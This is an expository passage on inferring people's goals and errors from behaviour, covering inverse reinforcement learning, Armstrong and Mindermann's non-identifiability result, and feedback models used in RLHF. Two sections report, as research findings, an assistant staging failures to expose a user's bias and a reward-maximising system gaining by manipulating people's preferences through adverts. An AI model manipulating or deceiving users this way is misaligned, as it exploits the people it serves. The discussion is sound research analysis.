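Standard IRL assumes that people judge an uncertain outcome by its average. Suppose a driver can either follow another car closely or hang back. Following closely carries a penalty of 10 if the car ahead brakes, which happens 30% of the time, and no penalty otherwise. Hanging back always carries a penalty of 4. The average penalty for following closely is 3, so a risk-neutral driver follows closely.

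A cautious driver might judge each option by the average of its worst 60% of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The car ahead brakes in half of those outcomes, which raises the average penalty for following closely to 5, so the driver hangs back. An assistant that assumes the driver is risk-neutral will infer that the driver's penalty for being caught too close when the car ahead brakes is at least 13.3.

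Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, use a whole family of such measures. Each one can be written as the worst average cost over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i q(i)\, Z(i)$$

Here $Z(i)$ is the cost of outcome $i$. The person is risk-neutral if $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst case if it contains every distribution. The cautious driver above acts as if the chance of braking were 50%. The method estimates both $\mathcal{P}$ and the person's cost weights by maximum likelihood, using a version of soft value iteration that replaces the average with ρ.

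Singh and colleagues asked ten people to follow a car in a driving simulator that chose a new manoeuvre at random every 1.5 seconds. They fitted each person's model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. For one highly cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model's prediction errors were about 22% smaller on average than a risk-neutral model's, although the risk-neutral model did clearly better in four of the 51 test segments. The fitted risk-sensitive model gave braking more weight than its true probability.

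The participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The extra weight on braking could therefore reflect caution or a mistaken estimate, and the model is designed to treat the two alike. Caution can also look like a stronger dislike of collisions. In the example above, a risk-neutral driver for whom braking is a loss of 16.7 would assign the same value to following closely as the cautious driver does. Only choices at other odds can distinguish the two drivers. If the car ahead were certain to brake, the cautious driver would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid following closely, and the other driver up to 16.7.

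### Foresight that changes with the situation

The short-sighted person in the corridor always looked four steps ahead, but real people may look further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic. State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), which Kim and colleagues introduced in November 2026, lets the planning depth vary from moment to moment. The method predicted how people cross roads and overtake.

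Training has two stages. The first produces the shared reward and a policy for each planning depth. The policy for depth $h$ learns from rewards summed explicitly over at most $h$ steps, and a separate estimate $V^h$ stands in for everything later. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for crossing the road, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for the highway. The second stage freezes the reward and the policies and fits a router, a small neural network that gives each depth a probability in each state. The predicted behaviour is the mixture

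$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

Kim and colleagues dropped the shaping term that standard adversarial IRL learns alongside the reward. Over a window of $h$ steps, that term would leave a value for the last state reached, mixing long-term value into a reward that all the depths share.

The table adds three methods to the earlier comparison of how often each one correctly predicted a participant's next action in new episodes.

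| Method | Crossing a road (52 people) | Overtaking on a highway (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, mixture chosen by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the mixture change with the state adds three to four percentage points over a fixed mixture with the same number of parameters. But behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, predicts the next action better than any of the IRL methods. When the models act on their own, SC-AIRL's success rates are slightly closer to the participants', differing by 17.8 percentage points on the road and 11.9 on the highway, compared with 19.0 and 14.1 for behaviour cloning.

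SC-AIRL predicted behavior better than standard adversarial IRL, but the two methods learned similar rewards. The average correlation between their rewards was about 0.75 for the road and 0.86 for the highway, nearly as high as between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how SC-AIRL models people's planning. Kim and colleagues do not treat the learned reward as the participant's true one or use it in other environments. Similarly, Evans and colleagues point out that a model may predict every cigarette of a smoker who wants to quit and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

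The planning depth measures how far a policy relies on explicit rewards instead of the learned estimate $V^h$. It is not a strict limit like the one in the corridor, because if $V^h$ were perfect, every depth would give the same average assessment of an action.

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaires and found that, on the road-crossing task, depths varied less in people with higher anxiety scores (a correlation of −0.295, p = 0.033). The correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation in ranks, and it weakened to −0.225 (p = 0.108) when they controlled for task score. It could also arise because people differ in their overall mix of depths, not in how they adapt to the situation.

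The second comparison was between motor impulsivity and the change in planning depth near a vehicle. After accounting for score, the correlation was +0.423 on the highway (p = 0.003) but −0.245 on the road (p = 0.080). Kim and colleagues explain the opposite signs by noting that people generally plan more deeply near a vehicle on the highway and less deeply near one on the road, and that both shifts are larger in impulsive people. This explanation is possible, but the highway measure was poorly reproducible between training runs (reliability 0.17 to 0.28).

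These results suggest that the inferred depth carries some information about differences within a group. They do not show that participants really planned to those depths, that anxiety or impulsivity changed their planning, or that the measure can diagnose anyone. A more direct test, which Kim and colleagues suggest, would be to change people's foresight on purpose, for example by adding time pressure, and check whether the inferred depth changes too. Training the extra policies took at least four times as much processor time as standard adversarial IRL.

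### People who are still learning

All the methods so far assume that a person's limits don't change while the assistant watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people whose choices improve. Their film viewer, who is still sampling genres, finds out how enjoyable each film was, but the assistant sees only which films the viewer chose.

One version of their theory assumes that the viewer is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total enjoyment lost by not choosing the best genre every time, and a no-regret learner's average loss per film shrinks towards zero. An assistant can predict that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the assistant's total loss is then at most the viewer's regret plus 1. In tasks with several states, the assistant does this separately for each state, and its total loss exceeds the viewer's regret by at most the number of states.

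In general, the assistant can learn only which choice is best. A viewer who watches only thrillers may like nothing else, or may like every genre equally. Both kinds of viewer are no-regret learners, and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the thrillers run out, the assistant has no basis for choosing what to suggest.

The other version assumes that the viewer makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on estimated rewards, and that these estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. The assistant counts how often the viewer chooses each genre and inverts the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, a viewer who has chosen 60 thrillers and 30 comedies seems to value thrillers log 2, or about 0.69, more than comedies. The viewer's early experiments distort these counts, but they matter less as the viewer makes more choices. If the viewer's total estimation error grows as the square root of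 the number of films, the assistant's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

This guarantee holds only if β is known and only after the viewer has tried every option. It is loose for options the viewer rarely chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann choice is not a model of exploration, and they tested neither version on human data.

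### Demonstrators who are never optimal

Some groups of demonstrators include nobody who does the whole task well. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the reasons. They assume only that demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible result by at most a stated amount $\epsilon_k$. The feasible reward set then contains every reward $r$ that satisfies

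$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the normalised expected return of policy π under $r$.

The corridor shows how this works if we ignore normalisation and treat the two trips as two demonstrators. The first demonstrator chose a snack worth 1 over a meal of unknown value. If we allow a shortfall of 9, the meal is worth at most 10. The second chose the meal, so if we allow no shortfall, the meal is worth at least 1. The range is therefore 1 to 10, which includes the true value of 10. If we instead allowed a shortfall of 5 on the first trip, the range would be 1 to 6, which excludes the true value. If we allowed 100, the range would be 1 to 101.

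If the stated limits are correct, the true reward always stays in the set, and each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved two further guarantees. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The other can hold even if every demonstrator is poor, but the limits must be both correct and tight enough that at least one demonstrator would exceed their limit under each seriously wrong reward.

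The method picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately weak baseline policy, to avoid useless candidates such as a reward that is the same everywhere.

In a test on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each simulated demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. The researchers took the policy that was best under the true reward and measured how far it fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to frequent behaviour and most demonstrators made the same mistakes.

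They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The inferred scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy IRL. Giving every answer the same score would have achieved 50%.

The method replaces a theory of human error with one number per demonstrator, but someone has to supply that number. When it is unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking performance on held-out data. This advice is practical but comes without a guarantee, and held-out performance may be hard to judge when nobody knows the true reward.

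### Choosing between explanations

A more detailed model of a person can also explain their behavior incorrectly. Suppose someone joins a gym, visits once and goes home without exercising. They may be a naive discounter who gave in to temptation, or they may have expected a quiet gym, found it crowded and decided exercising there wasn't worth the trouble. An assistant that considers only temptation will send reminders to someone who was put off by the crowd and wants to cancel, while one that considers only false beliefs will help someone who gave in to temptation cancel a membership they want to use.

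An assistant that allows for both explanations avoids committing to one too early, but it cannot determine from one visit which is right. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, people who had no background information about a walker also rated false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency as explanations.

More data helps only if the explanations predict different behaviour. The person who found the gym crowded will probably not renew. A naive discounter will renew, unless they have learned from the first month that they never go. They then behave like a sophisticated discounter and do not renew either. In that case the assistant observes the same behaviour from two people who want opposite things, and it would do better to ask them what they want.

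## Can a machine learn a person's goals and errors at the same time?

Not from behaviour alone. Every method so far starts with some assumption about the planner, even if it is only a limit on how badly a demonstrator can do. Without one, the assistant sees the combined result of two unknowns. If $p$ is the planner and $R$ the reward function, the person's policy is

$$\pi = p(R)$$

and the assistant has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from π. It is like trying to name two numbers from their sum: any first number will do, as long as the second can be anything.

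Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same is true of goals. To make the problem as easy as possible for the assistant, they assumed that it knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state. They showed that, even then, for any policy π and any reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof is to let $p$ be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

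More observation can't reduce this ambiguity, because the assistant already knows everything the person would do. That makes it worse than the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, which an assistant can reduce by watching the person in other environments.

Acting despite this ambiguity is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss under any reward function. The assistant can't exclude that reward function, because the person's behaviour rules none out.

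### Three explanations that fit anybody

The person who joins a gym and then goes home without exercising has a policy with two states. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy, including this one.

| State | Action | Does the person take it? | Reward for indifferent planner | Reward for greedy planner | Reward for anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
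| At home | Join | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| At home | Stay | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the gym | Exercise | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the gym | Leave | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The indifferent planner produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward is, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it produces the same behaviour if the reward is 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for any other action. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it also produces that behaviour if the 1 is changed to -1.

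An assistant would act very differently under each of these explanations. If nothing matters to the person, all help is equally good. Under the greedy explanation, the person never makes mistakes, so the assistant should sign them up for the gym and then drive them home. Under the anti-greedy explanation, they always do the wrong thing, so the assistant should talk them out of joining or, if they are already at the gym, get them to exercise.

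The sign reversal works on any pair of planner $p$ and reward $R$. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives back $p(R)$. A naive discounter who wants to be healthy therefore always acts the same way as someone who wants to be unhealthy and plans with the reversed planner.

### Why simplicity may not help

These explanations look contrived, and the usual way to get rid of contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this does not work. They measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest program that writes out an object. For any planner and reward that fit the policy,

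$$K(p_\pi, 0) \ \le\ K(\pi) + c_1 \ \le\ K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The first step holds because a program for the policy needs only a short addition, "ignore the reward", to become a program for the indifferent explanation. The second holds because a program for any planner and reward needs only a short addition, "apply one to the other", to produce the policy.

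The indifferent explanation is therefore at most a constant longer than the simplest one, and similar arguments cover the greedy and anti-greedy explanations. Reversing both signs also adds little, so a person's real goal and its exact opposite have explanations of nearly the same length.

How short these additions are depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward are written as "0" and every other pair takes pages to write, so the true pair would be the simplest. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

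The constants also matter because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If reversing both signs adds ten bits, the reversed explanation is about 1,000 times less probable. Simplicity could still work if the true explanation were the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the true account of a person's goals and errors is not the simplest explanation of their behaviour, but this part of their argument is a conjecture. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is, for example by explaining why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, sometimes with their own earlier judgements, which suggests that behaviour alone does not settle what is rational. These are good reasons for doubt, but the shortest program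 for someone's behaviour could still contain a planner working towards a goal. An explanation that treats the person as indifferent to every outcome would then have to contain the true one and would be slightly longer.

Some obvious fixes fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three explanations in the table, but still allows a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

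### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observed behaviour can supply these assumptions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) builds the same requirement into its definitions by making any inference from behaviour to its causes "subject to normative specifications".

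Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe she will win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe he will win because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

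We could separate them by looking at how she reached the decision, since one calculation uses the cards and the other uses Bob's manner. But that requires knowing what each step of her reasoning refers to. In practice, we would watch her play other hands, such as one in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would rely on normative assumptions to interpret those hands.

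Paul Christiano described the practical side of the problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the assistant has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress even on this version.

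Christiano was mainly concerned with assistants that should do better than people. A perfect model of someone's behaviour only lets an assistant copy them. To improve on them, it has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn this just by predicting the behaviour more accurately. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

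### Learning the planner with a neural network

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested whether a little extra information is enough to learn both goals and errors. The paper used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Gradient descent on the network's parameters can learn how someone plans. With those parameters fixed, gradient descent on the reward can learn what they want.

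Both versions of the method assume a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In the first version, the assistant knew the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks and then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. Skalse and Abate contrast this two-step approach with the setting of the theorem, where the assistant must learn both the planner and the reward from a single stream of behaviour.

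The second version gave the assistant no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner. Training then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together to fit the person's behavior.

The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with walls. The 12 demonstrators were simulated. One was optimal, and five each had a different bias: naive discounting, sophisticated discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence about where a step would lead, or underconfidence about it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward an assistant earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

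| Planner used for inference | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes an optimal person | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
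| Network, learned with neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Among the methods that used a neural network as the planner, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but the network itself was inaccurate. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1%, while the two learned planners earned 86.9% and 86.2% (the full results list 88.5% for the second). Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from this inaccuracy was much larger than the benefit of learning the planner.

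The results with noisy demonstrators complicate that conclusion, because the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones. It was built on the assumption that demonstrators act optimally, which was wrong here, and the results include no exact planner matched to noisy people. In this experiment, an exact planner could beat a learned one when its model was slightly wrong, but it did worse than both learned planners when its model was badly wrong.

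As the theorem would lead us to expect, the assistant in the last row, which had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start, learned almost nothing about the goal. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with only 25.7% for the exact planner, which had recovered the goal almost perfectly. High accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good, but anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

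### From behaviour straight to goals

The network's inaccuracy turned out to be a limitation of the methods of the time. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, left out the planner and trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Each training task has recordings of behaviour, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network, $f$, summarises the recordings, and another, $g$, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state $S$. Training minimises the average squared error:

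$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(g\big(S, f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N)\big) - R(S)\right)^2\right]$$

The recordings don't have to show competent behaviour. Someone who always stops one square short of the place they want is as informative as someone who reaches it, if the training data include enough people who do the same. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, the method makes the best inference the behaviour allows. It came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. It also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks, whereas nobody had extended the 2019 method beyond small grids.

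The theorem still holds, because the known rewards provide information that behaviour alone cannot. The people in the training data must also behave like the people the assistant will later meet.

Games are the easiest source of known rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. But we may learn little about people's mistakes about exercise by studying their mistakes at chess. Even in chess the reward is an assumption, since a parent playing a child may be trying to lose.

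### A biased person or a different world

Armstrong and Mindermann's assistant knows the environment but not the planner. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the reverse case, in which the assistant knows the user's decision rule but sees only the choices, not how they turned out. The simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as restaurants, each with a fixed chance of success. The user has a belief about each option's success rate, draws a random guess from each belief and picks the option with the highest guess. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes the user try uncertain options early and choose more consistently later.

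A user with a static bias misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. They register a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

An unbiased user in a world where the true rate is ν gets the same stream of impressions as the biased one, so they form the same beliefs and make each choice with the same probability. No method based only on the choices can tell the two users apart better than chance, however many choices are recorded.

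Suppose a good meal seems good to the user with probability $u = 0.3$, and a bad meal seems good with probability $v = 0.8$. A restaurant that serves good meals 60% of the time then seems good 50% of the time, while one that serves them only 20% of the time seems good 70% of the time. The user settles on the worse restaurant and behaves exactly like a contented customer in a town where that restaurant is the better one. An assistant that assumes these choices reflect the quality of the meals will keep booking it. It could detect the bias if it could also observe whether the meals were actually good.

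In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, the user registers every success but sometimes reinterprets failures as successes, more often the more confident they already are. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded only half the time, although a better one was available.

An assistant can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. Suppose the user's belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 5 times in 22, or 23% of the time, and will probably switch to another option. A user who registers all 16 failures as successes expects it to succeed 21 times in 22, or 95% of the time, and keeps choosing it.

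The theorems cover different biases, and two of the four cases are at least partly open.

| What the assistant does | Static bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watches choices only | Cannot identify the bias | Unknown |
| Forces failures | Learns nothing if the user registers every failure as a failure ($v = 0$); otherwise unknown how well this works | Can identify the bias, if the user is confident enough in the option beforehand |

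In simulations with a strong confirmation bias, 16 forced rounds identified the type of user with 95% accuracy, although the theory guaranteed success only after 260. A gentler test lets people choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. It took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but unbiased users had 9.6 failures on average instead of 16.1, because they gave up on the option sooner. With a much weaker bias, the gentler test did not reach this accuracy within 600 rounds.

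This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their assistant already has the person's response to every forced failure and still cannot infer the goal. Interventions work here because Biechy and colleagues allow only two kinds of user and specify how each one thinks. A customer who keeps going to a restaurant out of loyalty to its owner would also eat 16 bad meals there, and the test would classify them as biased.

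### Making people fail on purpose

Few people would put up with 16 failures in a row. Biechy and colleagues expect people to get frustrated, lose trust and leave. Any of these reactions would also spoil the test, since a person who leaves in annoyance looks like one who has calmly changed their mind. A person who stays may know better than the assistant. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show how to correct the bias, or that correcting it would make the person better off.

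Biechy and colleagues say that assistants should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with evidence that people can check for themselves. But consent may weaken the test, because an unbiased person who knows that some failures are staged has good reason to ignore them, and will then look biased.

An assistant that can change people's circumstances can also change their behaviour in ways that raise the reward it expects to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that a system maximising a person's expected reward can gain from manipulation even if it thinks the resulting preference is probably not genuine, as long as that preference is easy enough to satisfy.

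### Which extra information would settle the gym case?

The easiest information to add about the person who left the gym is an assumption that they are roughly competent. This rules out the perverse planner and the indifferent one, but it leaves open whether the person gave in to temptation or was put off by the crowd, because a roughly competent person could do either.

Known rewards would help if the assistant had seen the person when their goal was clear, such as when they were catching a train they had paid for, and had learned from this how often they give in to temptation. The assistant would still have to assume that they plan exercise the same way they plan journeys.

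An intervention could settle more, without deception or failure. For example, the assistant could offer to book a session at a quiet hour. If the person stays and exercises, the crowd was probably the problem. If they leave again, temptation becomes the more likely explanation. The assistant could also ask the person, but the answer is also a form of behaviour, and someone who expects to resist temptation next time may give the wrong one.

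## Do comparisons and corrections avoid the problems of demonstrations?

An assistant that asks people what they want still needs a model of how they answer. Likewise, a robot needs a model of how people behave when they push its arm or press its stop button. Such feedback spares people some of the work that causes errors in demonstrations, but it introduces other errors.

### One formula for four kinds of feedback

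Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind of feedback as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options, $C$. A grounding function ψ translates each option $c$ into a trajectory ξ, meaning a whole course of behaviour by the robot, or into a distribution over trajectories. The person then chooses $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

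where $r(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. Suppose a robot carries tea across a kitchen, and its owner wants it to keep off a white rug.

| Feedback | What the owner does | Options | Trajectory that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the robot around the rug | Every possible route | The route itself |
| Comparison | Picks the route around the rug over one across it | The two routes shown | The route itself |
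| Correction | Pushes the robot sideways as it nears the rug | Every possible push | The planned route, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop | Presses the button at the edge of the rug | Press or do nothing | The route so far and then standing still, or the whole planned route |

Under this reading, pressing stop both halts the robot and gives it evidence that standing still was better than crossing the rug, so it can plan around rugs in future. The robot can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the reward.

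For most kinds of feedback, the assistant has to guess which options the person considered, and a wrong guess can mislead it, as in the peanut example. A comparison largely avoids this problem because the assistant presents both options.

### The two-option case

With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the options have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the person prefers the first with probability

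$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}$$

With β = 1 and returns of 3 and 1, this is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.881.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, usually relies on this model. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a neural network $r_\theta$ that gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Fitting the reward model means minimising

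$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r_\theta(\text{chosen}) - r_\theta(\text{rejected}))\right)}$$

If the current scores are 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chooses the first answer and 2.13 when the rater chooses the second. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The gradient is larger when the model assigned the choice a lower probability, so its size is 0.119 if the rater chooses the first answer and 0.881 if the rater chooses the second.

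If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and raters compare every pair of complete runs, unlimited data determines all the returns up to a constant. The unknown constant is harmless when every run has the same length, but a problem can arise when people compare short clips of a task that can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a walk to a goal in which each step has a reward of −1. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but each step now earns 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep walking.

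### What the person no longer has to do

Someone comparing two finished trajectories doesn't have to find a good route or control a robot, so a mistaken belief about the joystick doesn't affect their choice. The short-sighted person in the corridor, who never considered the meal because it was five steps away, can see both trips in full and choose the one that reaches the meal.

Comparisons don't remove every bias, however. Suppose the person in the corridor considers both trips but has a discount factor of 0.4. The snack is then worth 0.4 to them and the meal about 0.26, so they still choose the snack.

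Comparisons may also be easier for people than demonstrations, in which case one value of β will not suit both. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to fit β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Simulated people gave feedback on a grid of 100 coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. In a calibration phase, the assistant saw five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. It then had to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

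When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the fitted value led to far better results than the usual default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. The comparison with returns of 3 and 1 shows why. Suppose the person picks the worse option by mistake, and the assistant is weighing the true reward against one with the two returns swapped. The mistake favours the wrong reward by only 1.2 to 1 if the assistant assumes β = 0.1, but by 22,000 to 1 if it assumes β = 5.

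Fitting β also helped with demonstrations from some systematically biased people, even though no β makes the Boltzmann-rational model correct for them. One simulated person discounted the future steeply and cared too much about the best moments. With the default β, the assistant lost 37% of the difference in reward between the best policy and random behaviour. Fitting β reduced this loss to 11%, and an exact model of the biases reduced it to 5%, though the margins of error of the last two figures overlap. Fitting didn't help with people who were too optimistic about uncertain outcomes, because no single β suited them across different rewards.

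The best kind of feedback to request also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful at first and comparisons better for refining the estimate later. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons were more informative from the start if the person was noisy enough, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy demonstrator chooses among many routes and often picks one that reveals little, whereas in a comparison the assistant can choose two routes that test something important.

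Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, using slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the assistant could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is small, and β is harder to estimate when people pursue their own goals instead of a known reward.

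### Raters who judge decisions

The Bradley–Terry model in RLHF usually assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure regret:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose someone in the kitchen wants a mug from cupboard A, and each step has a reward of −0.5. One clip shows two steps from square 3 towards A, and another shows two steps away from A. Both clips have a total reward of −1, so the usual model predicts an even split. But each step away adds two steps to the trip, so the second clip has a regret of 2 while the first has none. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 88.1% of people will prefer the first clip.

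Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing, so it was better but still left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model also led to nearly optimal play more often when the assistant had few preferences to learn from, while both models always led to nearly optimal play with larger datasets.

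*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of confusing the two, which can produce a reward that works only in the original surroundings. In the kitchen, an assistant that treats regret-based choices as if they were based on total reward could learn a score of 0 for stepping left and −1 for stepping right, the kind of reward that earlier made it run into a table.

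The regret model also brings back part of the planning problem, because it assumes that raters can recognise the best decision and judge regret against it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible when raters lack expertise.

### Changing how raters answer

Developers could also try to get raters to choose the way the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the delivery game, comparing each group with a control group. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model.

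| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | No |

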